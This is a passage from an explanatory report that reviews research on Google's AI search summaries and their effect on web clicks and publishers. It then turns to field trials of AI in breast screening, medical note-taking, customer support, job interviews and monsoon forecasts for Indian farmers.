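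Google says it shows a summary when one would add something to the ordinary results and it has high confidence in the answer, and that it limits summaries on sensitive, dangerous or fast-changing topics. It doesn't publish the rules, so outsiders have to infer them by running searches. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 queries from Google's own lists of trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026, each in a fresh browser with no history.

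Overall, 13.7% of the queries produced a summary. The rate was 64.7% for queries that began with a question word and 9.5% for the rest. Among question words, "how" produced a summary 84.3% of the time and "who" 47.9%. Longer queries also produced summaries more often, with a rate of 3.4% for two-word queries and 58.1% for those of six words or more. Queries about politics produced one less often than average (7.5%), as Google's policy implies, while queries about health did so much more often (26.6%).

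Xu and colleagues suggest that less experienced searchers may see more summaries because they tend to type whole questions. Joan, the invented 70-year-old, would probably get a summary if she typed "how do I get moss off my patio", while a more experienced searcher who typed "patio moss" might get only links.

### How many searches produce a summary

Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, measured how widely Google showed AI summaries. They ran 12,000 queries in 243 countries and territories in 2024 and repeated them in 2025, so that any change would come from Google and not from what people searched for. They found summaries in seven countries in 2024 and in 229 in 2025, though not in France, Turkey, Iran, China or Cuba. Most countries with summaries had them on 55% to 70% of the queries, but the rate was only 7.4% in Iceland and 8.3% in Somalia. In the United States, the rate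 rose from 42% to 67%.

The share of Covid queries that returned an AI summary rose from 1% to 66% in the same period. Aral and colleagues link this to an executive order on online speech that President Trump signed on the first day of his second term. Their data come from two points a year apart, so the data can't show when the change happened or separate it from the general expansion of AI summaries.

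Estimates of the American share vary widely because researchers counted different searches. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed searches by the 900 US adults in Pew's browsing panel, recorded in March 2025. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, logged the searches of volunteers in an experiment. Liu (2026), in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*, cites an estimate from the web-traffic company Similarweb.

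| Source | Period | Searches counted | Share with a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | March 2025 | Google searches by 900 adults | 18% |
| Aral and colleagues | 2025 | A fixed list of 12,000 queries | 67% |
| Agarwal and Sen | January–February 2026 | Desktop searches by volunteers | 41% to 42% |
| Xu and colleagues | March–April 2026 | Trending queries | 13.7% |
| Similarweb | Mid-2026 | US Google searches | 43% |

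The fixed list draws partly on collections of questions, which raises its figure. More than half of the trending queries were about sports, where summaries are less common, which lowers their figure. The two recent figures based on people's actual searches are almost the same, so about two in five American searches now produce a summary. Similarweb's estimate a year earlier was 15%, close to the 18% for Pew's panel.

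### What people in Pew's panel did next

Chapekis and colleagues recorded what people did after 91,121 visits to Google results pages. People clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits to pages with one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one.

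The tracking software recorded the addresses of the results pages but not their contents, so Pew loaded the pages again on 10 and 11 April, between ten days and six weeks after the searches. Google may have added or dropped summaries by then, so some searches are probably in the wrong group. If those errors were random, the true gap in clicks would be wider than 8% against 15%. Pew also counted clicks on only the first three sources in each summary, so the 1% figure for clicks on sources may be slightly too low.

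A bigger problem is that searches that produce a summary differ in kind from those that don't. Someone who asks how tall Everest is may want one number and click on nothing, with or without a summary, and such questions are the most likely to produce one. The gap remained when Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length and form of the query and for each person's habits. But they could not adjust for every difference between the two kinds of search, and they say their data cannot establish cause.

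### An experiment that removed the summaries

Agarwal and Sen dealt with this problem by hiding summaries from some people at random. In January 2026 they recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They accepted only regular Google users who had Chrome as their only browser. The 1,065 people who qualified installed a browser extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks.

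The extension randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. A control group of 396 people saw Google as usual. For another 374, the extension deleted every AI summary as the page loaded and moved the links up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode for every search. More than 95% of people in the first two groups later said they had noticed no change or weren't sure, so few can have changed their behaviour because they knew what the study was about.

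In the group with hidden summaries, the extension still logged when Google would have shown one, so the researchers could compare the same kind of search with and without a summary. They released the paper in April and revised it in June. The table uses the June figures, as reported by PPC Land, for searches that triggered a summary. It uses the April figures for the more detailed comparisons.

| Type of search | Measure | Summary shown | Summary hidden |
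|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered a summary (June) | Clicks on websites per search | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Triggered a summary (June) | Searches with no click on a website | 73% | 54% |
| Summary at the top of the page (April) | Clicks on websites per search | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Summary lower down (April) | Clicks on websites per search | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| No summary triggered (April) | Clicks on websites per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |

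When summaries appeared, they cut clicks by 39.8% and made zero-click searches (those that end without a visit to any website in the results) 34.5% more common. In the April version, the figures were 0.38 clicks with summaries and 0.61 without, a cut of 38%. The last row is a check on the method, because the extension changed nothing on pages with no summary. The small difference there could be due to chance. According to Liu, a second randomised experiment, by Wang and colleagues, also found a cut of about 40%.

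To find the loss across all searches, multiply the share of searches with a summary by the clicks lost on each:

1,000 × 0.41 × (0.62 − 0.37) = 102.5

Websites lose about 103 clicks for every 1,000 searches. Using the April figures, the loss is 1,000 × 0.42 × (0.61 − 0.38), or about 97. People in the control group clicked on websites about 530 times per 1,000 searches, so without summaries they would have clicked about 630 times. The 40% cut on searches with a summary therefore amounts to about 16% across all searches.

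Counting by person gives a similar result. In the April version, people who stayed for the full two weeks and saw summaries averaged 98 searches and 16 clicks from searches that triggered a summary. Those whose summaries were hidden averaged 93 searches and 23.5 such clicks. That is 163 and 253 clicks per 1,000 searches, a gap of 90. The difference in searches was small enough to be due to chance, so there is no sign that summaries lead people to search more.

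The effect varied somewhat between people. In the April version, hiding summaries added 0.18 clicks per search among people aged 37 or under and 0.32 among older people. It added 0.15 among people who were less comfortable with AI tools and 0.28 among those who were more comfortable. Agarwal and Sen did not report results by chatbot use, but the less comfortable group is probably the closest to non-users, and summaries reduced their clicks too.

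### Whether people were better off

After the two weeks, participants rated Google from 1 to 5 on overall satisfaction, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it. All three ratings averaged about 4 in both groups, with no meaningful differences. Agarwal and Sen conclude that summaries reduce visits to websites without a measurable improvement for users.

The conclusion is fair for what they measured, but the ratings could easily miss a small benefit. People rated Google as a whole, and nearly all of those without summaries didn't know anything was missing. Someone who saved ten seconds on each of 40 searches might give the same score as someone who saved nothing. The survey also didn't test whether people found the right answer. Aral and colleagues cite two other experiments in which search tools built on language models halved the time people took to do a task. People were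 about as accurate as with ordinary search when the model was right, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong.

The sample also limits how widely the results apply. The participants were Americans with an average age of about 38 who search on a desktop computer and take paid online studies. The experiment didn't cover phones, where a summary can fill the whole screen, and it provides little evidence about people over 65, the group least likely to use chatbots.

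### The group sent to AI Mode

According to PPC Land's account of the revised paper, people in the third group clicked on websites least often, 0.36 times per search compared with 0.53 in the control group. They also rated Google about a point lower on each of the three satisfaction questions. One would expect both results if AI Mode replaces visits to websites and many people dislike having no alternative.

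Many people in this group left it. Some uninstalled the extension, and others got around it with tools that add the "udm=14" code. Random assignment makes groups comparable only if people stay in them, and those who remained in AI Mode were probably the ones who minded it least, so their ratings are likely to be higher than the whole group's would have been. The bias in the click figure is harder to judge. People content to read AI answers may click less whatever page they see, which would exaggerate the effect. But Agarwal and Sen also counted a conversation with several questions as one search, which would make clicks per search look higher than they were. They treat this part of the study as exploratory, and its best evidence may be that so many people dropped out.

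### A check with Wikipedia

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used data from the actual launch of Google's AI summaries. Google made the summaries standard in the United States in May 2024, but users in Germany and France did not get them by default until 2025 or later. Many Wikipedia articles exist in English, German and French, and Wikipedia publishes how many visits each one gets from search engines. If summaries reduce visits, the English versions should have lost more visits than the German and French versions after May 2024. Economists call this comparison a difference-in-differences.

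The researchers matched about 500,000 articles in English and German and 531,000 in English and French, and followed them from December 2023 to December 2024. In the October 2026 version of the study, visits from search to the English articles fell by 5.45% compared with the German ones and by 4.82% compared with the French. The researchers estimate the loss at about 100 million visits a month. Xu and colleagues quote a fall of about 15%, from an earlier version of the study.

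The 5% fall in Wikipedia visits is much smaller than the experiment's 16%, but it includes many readers who saw no summaries. Only about 40% of visits to English Wikipedia come from the United States. If American readers accounted for the whole fall, their visits dropped by roughly 13% (5.1 ÷ 0.4). That is an upper estimate, since Google brought summaries to other countries during 2024. Summaries were also less common in 2024 than in 2026, and Wikipedia is one of the sites they cite most, which may have brought back some visits.

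The Wikipedia result assumes that, without summaries, search visits to all three language editions would have changed at the same rate. The researchers found no drop when they repeated the analysis with a false launch date of March 2024. They also tested how much the editions could have drifted apart for other reasons. The result holds if the drift after May was up to 40% of the largest drift before the launch for German, and up to 35% for French, so a drift as large as the biggest earlier one would leave the cause in doubt. A comparison with the Japanese edition gave a fall of 16.5%, which suggests that the estimated size depends a good deal on the edition used for comparison. The study alone would be moderate evidence, but it found an effect in the same direction as the randomised experiments.

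AI summaries do not hurt every site. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite Zhang and colleagues (2026), who found that Reddit communities had more comments and commenters after summaries arrived. Reddit rarely ranks first in ordinary results but is one of the sites that summaries cite most, so a summary can bring it readers it would otherwise have missed.

### Accuracy and sources

People who read a summary without clicking any links depend on its accuracy. Xu and colleagues used a language model to split 7,491 summaries into 98,020 claims and check each claim against the pages the summary cited. They found that 89.0% of the claims matched the sources. The cited pages contradicted 2.7% and disagreed with each other about 1.4%. Another 7.0% did not appear in the cited pages. Summaries averaged about 13 claims, so a typical one had one or two that its sources did not support.

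One summary stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, when its sources described a flight that loops around the Moon without entering orbit. Such errors rarely do harm, but Aral and colleagues describe a worse one. Google's AI reported that women who had abortions were more likely to get infections, although the study it referred to had found the higher risk in women who decided against an abortion.

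The 11% is not an error rate, because a claim with no support in the cited pages can still be true, and a claim that matches its source is false if the source is wrong. Xu and colleagues also could not read social media posts or text behind paywalls, so some of the 7.0% may have had support there. To check their method, they had two people review 100 of the model's verdicts, and 98 matched the reviewers' own. Southern (2026) reports in *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode* that Google has since moved the hardest questions to that newer model, so the rate may now be different.

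Researchers disagree about whether AI summaries cite more credible sources than ordinary search results do. Aral and colleagues found that summaries cite fewer highly credible sites and more unreliable ones. Xu and colleagues found that the sites cited in summaries were more credible on average, scoring 0.73 out of 1, compared with 0.61 for first-page links. Aral and colleagues sorted sites into broad categories, while Xu and colleagues used a continuous score, and the two teams ran different queries in different years. Xu and colleagues' score covered only 60% of cited links and 49% of first-page links, and left out many social media pages. Summaries cited YouTube, Wikipedia and Facebook most often. The disagreement remains unresolved, but the newer study is the better guide to summaries in 2026.

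Links affect how much people trust a summary, even when they don't open them. In an earlier experiment by Aral's team, adding references made people trust AI search results more, including when the references were wrong or invented. The effect was larger among people with less education.

### Google's reply

Google disputes that summaries harm websites. It says they make searching easier, satisfy users and send people to useful pages through their links. When Pew published its findings in July 2025, Google objected to "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land. Liz Reid, who runs Search, described visits that come through summaries as "higher-quality clicks" from people who are more ready to buy and stay longer. Nick Fox, another Google executive, said "from our point of view the web is thriving".

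Google's criticism of Pew's method was reasonable, because Pew collected the pages after a delay and compared different kinds of searches. The experiment has neither weakness, and it found a reduction in clicks almost as large as the halving in Pew's data.

Agarwal and Sen also test the claim about quality in their revised paper. If summaries mainly prevented pointless visits, the extra visits in the group without summaries should have been of lower quality. But people in that group were no more likely to press the back button or leave within ten seconds, and they spent about as long on the sites. Agarwal and Sen did not measure purchases, so Reid could still be right that visitors who come through a summary buy more.

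Other data appear favorable to Google. Among searches that showed a summary, the share that ended without a click fell from more than 45% in January 2025 to 38% in October, according to figures from the marketing firm Semrush reported by AdExchanger. People may be clicking more as they get used to summaries, or the share may have fallen because Google began adding summaries to different kinds of searches. Aral and colleagues found that summaries became more than four times as common in 2025 on searches for a particular website, in the seven countries that already had summaries. People who make those searches usually click, so adding summaries to them would lower the zero-click rate even if nobody changed their habits.

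### What publishers lose

A travel writer who has never used a chatbot can lose income because Google's AI summaries answer her readers' questions using her articles. These losses are hard to measure from outside, and publishers' own accounts are the weakest evidence. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and that the company cut 21% of its staff. But that period began two years before Google launched the summaries, so they can't explain all of the fall.

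Xu and colleagues mention The Planet D, a travel blog that closed after its traffic fell by 90%. In the experiment, a summary at the top of the page cut clicks by a little under half. An average effect of that size would not explain the blog's loss, even if all its visits had come from searches with summaries. Either summaries reduced clicks much more for travel advice than for other subjects, or the blog had other problems too, such as a lower place in Google's ranking.

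Members of the Professional Publishers Association, a British trade body, reported more modest figures. According to Digiday, many of their titles saw the share of searchers who click through fall by 10% to 25% in a year while their place in the results stayed the same. A lower ranking therefore doesn't explain the fall, although the association was gathering evidence to persuade a regulator. If the experiment's 16% drop applied to a magazine that gets half its visits from Google, the magazine would lose about 8% of its visits.

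Websites lose little advertising income per search, but the total loss is large. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that publishers earn about $9 to $31 per thousand page views. If each lost click is one lost page view, losing 103 clicks per thousand searches costs websites about $1 to $3. Xu and colleagues found that only about half of the pages cited in summaries carry display advertising, so the average loss is probably closer to half that amount. Google loses little by comparison, since Agarwal and Sen found no change in clicks on sponsored links.

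Zero-click searches also have causes other than AI, such as people checking the weather or correcting their spelling and searching again. UCLA Anderson Review reports that up to 68% of American Google searches ended without a click to an outside website in early 2026. In the experiment's April version, 60% of all searches ended that way when people saw summaries and 50% did when the extension hid them, so most zero-click searches would have happened without the summaries.

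### Almost no sites opted out

Until 2026, a website that wanted to stay out of Google's AI summaries had to leave Google Search or lose the short descriptions under its links. In June, the British competition regulator ordered Google to let publishers opt out without a penalty, and on 31 August Google made an opt-out setting available to all websites worldwide. Google says using it does not affect a site's position in the ordinary results.

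Liu studied what websites did in the first eleven weeks. Only a site's owner can see the setting, so Liu looked for sites that stayed in the top ten results but stopped appearing as sources in the summaries. Sites that already blocked AI companies from collecting their text had the clearest reason to leave the summaries, so the study compared about 22,000 of them with 180,000 sites that did not block AI companies, using the results pages for 129,000 search terms.

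After a week, more than 99.5% of a group of 14,871 blockers were still appearing in summaries, and by mid-November the share of sites without citations had not risen. Google was citing the typical blocker slightly more often than before, by 1.1 percentage points relative to the other sites. It still cited Penske Media and Chegg, which had sued it over the summaries, as often as before.

The method relies on inference, but one case tests it directly. Zyppy, a marketing firm, announced that it had opted out for most of September, and it disappeared from the summaries in Liu's data as expected. Liu could have missed sites that excluded only some of their pages or that left for a few weeks between checks. The study also covers a short period, and some publishers may have been waiting for others to go first. When Google announced the setting in June, sites did not yet have the click data they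 needed to decide whether to opt out, according to *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out* (Southern, 2026).

Publishers probably stay in AI summaries mainly because leaving doesn't bring readers back. If one travel site withdraws, Google can write the summary from other sites, and people still have less reason to click on anything. The site also loses the visits its citation brought. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen report that these visits made up about 8% of all clicks in their data, and argue that opting out does not address the main cause of the lost traffic. Some publishers also have a financial reason to stay, since Google reportedly pays about a hundred invited publishers when their work contributes to an AI answer.

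The low take-up therefore doesn't show that publishers are content, because each one may do better by staying in even though all of them would do better if nobody took part. The right to refuse could still help a hard-to-replace publisher negotiate payment, but Liu had no data on payments. The British regulator has given Google until March 2027 to let sites withhold individual pages, which would allow a publisher to protect its most valuable articles and leave the rest in.

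## Trials of AI in health care, customer service and hiring

In their search experiment, Agarwal and Sen measured how AI summaries affected the people searching. A few hospitals, companies and government bodies have likewise used AI with some patients, customers or job applicants and not with others, so researchers can measure its effects on people who had no say in its use.

### Breast screening in Sweden

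Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 to have a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and two radiologists normally read each one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a trial of AI in this programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard double reading or AI-supported reading, then followed them for two years.

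In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. If a tenth of examinations score 10, each examination gets 1.1 readings on average instead of 2, a 45% reduction. The measured reduction was 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

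The table's counts come from The Lancet's press release, carried in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). An interval cancer is one that a doctor diagnoses after a clear mammogram, either before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
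| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 without it. That is 29% more, or about one extra cancer for every 700 women. Among the first 80,033 women, radiologists recalled 2.2% for further tests with AI support and 2.0% without it, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*.

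The evidence on interval cancers is weaker than the publicity suggested. These cancers tend to be more aggressive, so a fall in their number would be a sign that the extra detection was doing good. The press release announced a 12% reduction, but the difference was 11 cancers among almost 106,000 women. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.65 to 1.18, or from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The researchers set out to show that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the result narrowly met that standard.

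Sensitivity rose by a statistically significant amount, mostly because the radiologists found more cancers at screening rather than because fewer appeared afterwards. If the AI group had the same number of interval cancers as the comparison group (93), its sensitivity would still have been 338 ÷ 431, or 78%.

The AI group had 65 more cancers in total, although random assignment should have produced two groups with about the same amount of disease. Without AI, some of the 65 would probably have been found at the next screening or later. Others may be cancers that would never have made the woman ill, in which case finding them led to treatment she didn't need. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel considers real benefit more likely, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The next round of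 screening should help to settle the question, since radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group if AI support mainly finds them earlier.

MASAI does not show whether fewer women die of breast cancer, which would take many more years to establish. It also tested the score and the marks together, so its results don't show which of them helped.

### Note-taking during doctors' visits

AI note-taking tools, or ambient scribes, record conversations between doctors and patients and draft the medical notes. Most of the trial evidence on them concerns doctors. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*, a review, describes a randomised trial of two such products, DAX and Nabla. Clinicians using DAX and Nabla scored 2.8 and 2.7 points higher, respectively, on a well-being questionnaire, and DAX users also reported a lighter workload.

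The most concrete gain for patients in the review comes from a study at several sites, where clinicians with an AI scribe spent 13.4 fewer minutes on electronic records per eight hours of scheduled appointments. That is about 50 seconds per visit if the eight hours are divided into sixteen half-hour visits. The clinicians also saw 0.49 more patients a week, so a clinic with ten of them could offer about five more appointments a week. Neither figure measures how well doctors listened or how quickly patients recovered.

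A hospital service on Australia's Gold Coast tried an AI scribe in its outpatient clinics for 16 weeks in 2024. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports that the experience of patients and staff was largely positive. The trial was not randomised, and patients may have been rating a pleasant appointment rather than the tool. Clinicians accepted 58% of the drafts without changes, but this is an imperfect measure of accuracy because a busy doctor can overlook a mistake. The evaluation also found some invented or incorrect content.

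Whether an AI scribe helps also depends on what it replaces. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a study of 710 emergency visits in which notes made with AI were about as good as those from human scribes for adults, but worse for children. Doctors also spent more time in the notes section of the record with the AI than with a human scribe. A hospital that replaces its human scribes with software could therefore save money, but its doctors might spend more time on notes and its notes for children might be worse.

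An error in an AI-written note can harm a patient without the patient knowing it. If the software leaves out an allergy, the harm may come months later, when another doctor relies on the record. *The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education* lists the health effects of such errors and the tools' accuracy with different accents as open questions. Serious errors are probably rare, so a trial would need very many patients to detect the harm they cause. Use of the tools has grown much faster than the evidence on these harms. *Real-world evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care* covers a system that clinicians had used 2.3 million times, but the outcomes in its title are clinicians' experience, agreement in meaning and efficiency at work.

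### Customer support

The best-known study of AI in customer service is *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by the economists Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond. A software company gave its support agents an assistant that suggested replies during text chats with customers. The agents could use, edit or ignore the suggestions. Because the company introduced the tool gradually, the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who did not yet have it. The study covered 5,172 agents.

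Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better. The most experienced and skilled became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

Customers gained less than the company did. Their chats were shorter, and they were more polite and less likely to ask for a manager, which suggests they were less frustrated, but their satisfaction scores barely changed. Customers served by new agents probably benefited from the tool, while those served by veterans may have received slightly worse answers.

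The company did not randomly choose who got the tool first, so the comparison is less reliable than MASAI's. If managers started with teams that were already improving, some of the gain would have happened anyway. The rollout also predates ChatGPT, and current models are far more capable. The main limitation is that the study covers a tool that helps a human agent, so it can't show how customers fare when software answers them without human review. The experiment on job interviews comes closer to that, because the AI held the whole conversation.

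### Job interviews

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) tested AI voice agents as interviewers for real jobs. They ran the test at PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that was filling 48 postings for entry-level customer service work in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). The firm randomly assigned applicants to an interview with its AI agent, an interview with a human recruiter, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters assessed all the interviews and decided whom to hire.

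The firm received 70,884 applications and randomised the 67,056 that were eligible, according to the review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026). The main comparison covers the 53,660 applicants whom the firm sent directly to either a human or an AI interviewer. Those interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer than those interviewed by a human. If 100 in every 1,000 applicants received an offer after a human interview, about 112 would after an AI interview.

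The 2025 abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), also reports that 18% more applicants started a job and 17% more were still in it after 30 days. Both figures are based on all applicants, so retention rose mostly because more people started. People hired after an AI interview were about as likely to stay for a month as other hires.

Jabarian and Henkel use the interview transcripts to explain the result. The AI's interviews were more consistent across applicants and drew out more of the information recruiters needed. Recruiters may instead have been more lenient when they assessed AI interviews. Leniency should have produced weaker recruits, but the people hired were no less productive and no more likely to leave within the month, which supports Jabarian and Henkel's explanation. A month is too short to show whether the jobs suited the recruits.

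Applicants did not seem to mind the AI much. Nearly four in five chose it when given the option, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, although that may reflect how soon they could book an interview. Applicants interviewed by the AI rated the interview about as highly as those interviewed by a person, but found the AI much less natural to talk to. Technical problems disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews. Recruiters also took about twice as long to review an AI interview as a human one, which reduced the firm's gain.

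### Monsoon forecasts by text message

Many Indian farmers must decide what to plant, and how much, before they know when the monsoon will arrive. Seeds sown after a false start to the rains can die in the dry spell that follows. In 2025 the Indian agriculture ministry sent 38 million farmers in 13 states forecasts, weeks in advance, of when the rains would start in their area. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind the messages.

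It combines two AI weather models, one from Google and one from the European weather centre ECMWF, with a statistical model of what a farmer could work out unaided. In one region, historical records give a 9% chance that the rains will start in the week after 26 June. But a farmer who has seen no lasting rain by 26 June can rule out earlier dates. The rains start that late in only about a fifth of years, so the chance for the coming week rises from 9% to 42%.

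At longer range, the AI models alone did not reliably beat this simple update, so the team sent out blended forecasts instead. In tests on the years 2000 to 2024, the blended forecasts for one week ahead had a Brier score about 15% better than the simple update's. The Brier score measures how far the stated probabilities were from what happened. The advantage shrank further ahead but lasted to four weeks. Only this advantage is the effect of AI, because the ministry could have sent farmers the simple update without any AI.

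The 2025 monsoon was hard to forecast. It reached southern India early, advanced for about a week and then stopped for almost three weeks, but the forecast predicted the pause, according to the University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*.

The ministry sent a message to 38 million farmers, but the evidence that they acted on it is much weaker. After the season, government call centres phoned farmers in two states, and between 31% and 52% said they had adjusted their planting decisions, according to IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods*. Farmers adjust their planting every year, and the survey had no comparison group that went without the forecast. Some farmers may also have told the government caller what they thought the government wanted to hear. Taking 31% of 38 million would therefore not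 give the number of farmers who changed their planting because of the forecasts.

The trial evidence is for a different forecast, from the Potsdam Institute in Germany. In *The value of forecasts*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 250 villages in the Indian state of Telangana to receive the forecast, an offer of insurance against a late monsoon, or neither. The forecast went to 497 households in 100 villages, and 495 households in another 100 villages served as a comparison group, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India*. Because the forecast was for an average year, it was good news for farmers who had expected a late monsoon and bad news for those who had expected an early one.

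| What the farmer had expected | Land cultivated | Spending on the farm |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier monsoon than the forecast | 22% less | About 10% less (could be chance) |
| Roughly what the forecast predicted | No change | No change |
| A later monsoon than the forecast | 21% more | 31% more |

Farmers who had expected a late monsoon were also 33% more likely to plant crops for sale, such as cotton. The two groups changed their planting in opposite directions, as theory predicts, which is good evidence that an accurate early forecast affects what farmers plant. The effect on income is less clear. Floods destroyed many crops that year, and profits did not rise measurably for any group. Across all the farmers who received the forecast, food consumption per person was 7% higher, and a combined index of welfare rose slightly.

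Aitken and colleagues argue that changed decisions are a better test than profits. A cautious farmer may reasonably choose a drought-resistant seed that yields less in a normal year, and that choice would look like a loss in a study of a single season. Their argument depends on farmers understanding the forecast. A farmer who takes a 30% chance of rain to mean that rain is certain will also change his planting, and may lose his crop.

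Neither the survey nor the Telangana trial shows what a text message does by itself. The state of Odisha added recorded voice calls in 57 randomly chosen areas. *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India–Kharif 2025*, by PxD, a non-profit that helped to design the messages, describes a comparison of 1,007 farmers in those areas with 1,051 elsewhere. But farmers in every area got the texts, according to *Experimental study of Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination (Round 1)* (Harigaya, 2025), so the comparison can measure only the effect of the calls. The economist Michael Kremer, who helped to lead the work, has claimed that such forecasts probably earn farmers more than $100 for each dollar the government spends, but this is a projection, not a trial result.

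### Who gained and what they were told

The table sets the result for the person beside the result for the organisation. It includes only effects that the studies measured.

| Case | Result for the person | Result for the organisation | What the person could know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | More cancers found at screening | 44% less reading | Could opt out, but did not know which group she was in |
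| AI notes | Slightly more appointments; some false content in notes | Less strain on doctors and less time on records | Depends on the clinic |
| Customer support | Shorter chats, about the same satisfaction | 15% more problems resolved per hour | The agent alone saw the suggestions |
| Job interviews | 12% more offers | More recruits, but slower reviews | Spoke to the AI directly |
| Monsoon texts | Not yet measured for the 2025 texts | A cheap way to reach millions | Received a forecast without asking for one |

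People gained most clearly where AI improved the decision about them, as in screening and hiring. Where it mainly saved staff time, the benefit to the public depends on what the organisation does with that time. Gommers suggests that radiologists who spend less time reading mammograms could see other patients sooner, but MASAI did not measure waiting times. The support company could use the time saved to answer customers faster or to employ fewer agents.

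According to the trial's registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)*, the researchers did not tell the women or the nurses which group each woman was in. This makes the evidence stronger, because knowing that AI had read her scan could not lead a woman to worry more or visit her doctor sooner. Hospitals that use the system routinely do not have this reason to withhold the information. Women notice no difference during the examination, according to Lund University, so they will learn about the AI only if the clinic tells them.

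For job applicants, knowing about the AI matters most if they can act on it. About four in five chose the AI interviewer, and the rest preferred a person. If a firm drops human interviews because the AI gets better results on average, those who preferred a person lose that option. Some applicants assigned to the AI refused to take part.

Farmers, by contrast, needed to know how far to trust the forecast, regardless of who or what had made it. The messages gave probabilities, so a farmer with savings could take a risk that a poorer neighbour would avoid.

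### From a trial to ordinary use

Many Swedish regions have begun to use AI in breast screening, according to Lund University. Two non-randomized studies cited by the European expert panel found that AI support raised detection by 17% and 18%, compared with 29% in MASAI. The smaller gains don't necessarily mean that AI helps less outside a trial, because the studies took place in other settings and the women or radiologists with AI support may have differed from those without it.

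Software also changes after a trial ends. The MASAI trial used version 1.7 of its program. When researchers compared it with version 2.1 on past mammograms, the newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older one. This apparent improvement also changes which women's mammograms go to a second radiologist. A hospital that installs the update is using a system the trial did not test, and can find out how it performs only by tracking its own results.

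Staff elsewhere may also differ from the radiologists in MASAI, who had moderate to high experience. In the customer support study, AI helped novices most, which suggests that less experienced radiologists might gain more. But they might also be less willing to overrule a low AI score when they see something suspicious. MASAI does not show which effect would be larger.

In hiring, much depends on how a firm uses AI. PSG used it in place of a human interview that applicants would have had anyway. In another experiment, described in *Better Together* (2025), the AI interview was an extra step that took 30 to 40 minutes. The researchers invited all 4,323 applicants, and only 1,108 finished. The other three quarters may have included people with less free time or a poor connection as well as people who didn't much want the job. Some firms also let AI judge the answers, a practice that *A Brave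 New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) describes as widespread. Jabarian and Henkel's experiment did not test this, because people did all the judging.

Average results can hide worse outcomes for particular groups. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes an audit of a partly automated public employment service, covering about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between 2017 and 2022. The system looked fair overall, but the auditors found disparities by age and salary when they split the records into groups. An applicant who suspects such a disparity may have to go to court to find out whether it exists.

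Some effects only appear when everyone uses the AI. If the employers in the Philippines had a fixed number of vacancies, applicants with an AI interview may have taken offers from applicants with a human one, and moving everyone to AI interviews would not produce 12% more jobs. Similarly, the price of cotton doesn't move when 497 households plant more of it, but it might if millions did. Burlig (2024), in *Forecasts at scale*, registered a trial to measure this by texting a forecast to 90% of farmers on the ministry's messaging list in some parts of Telangana and 30% in others. Comparing farmers in the same area who were and weren't sent the forecast would also show the effect of the texts themselves.

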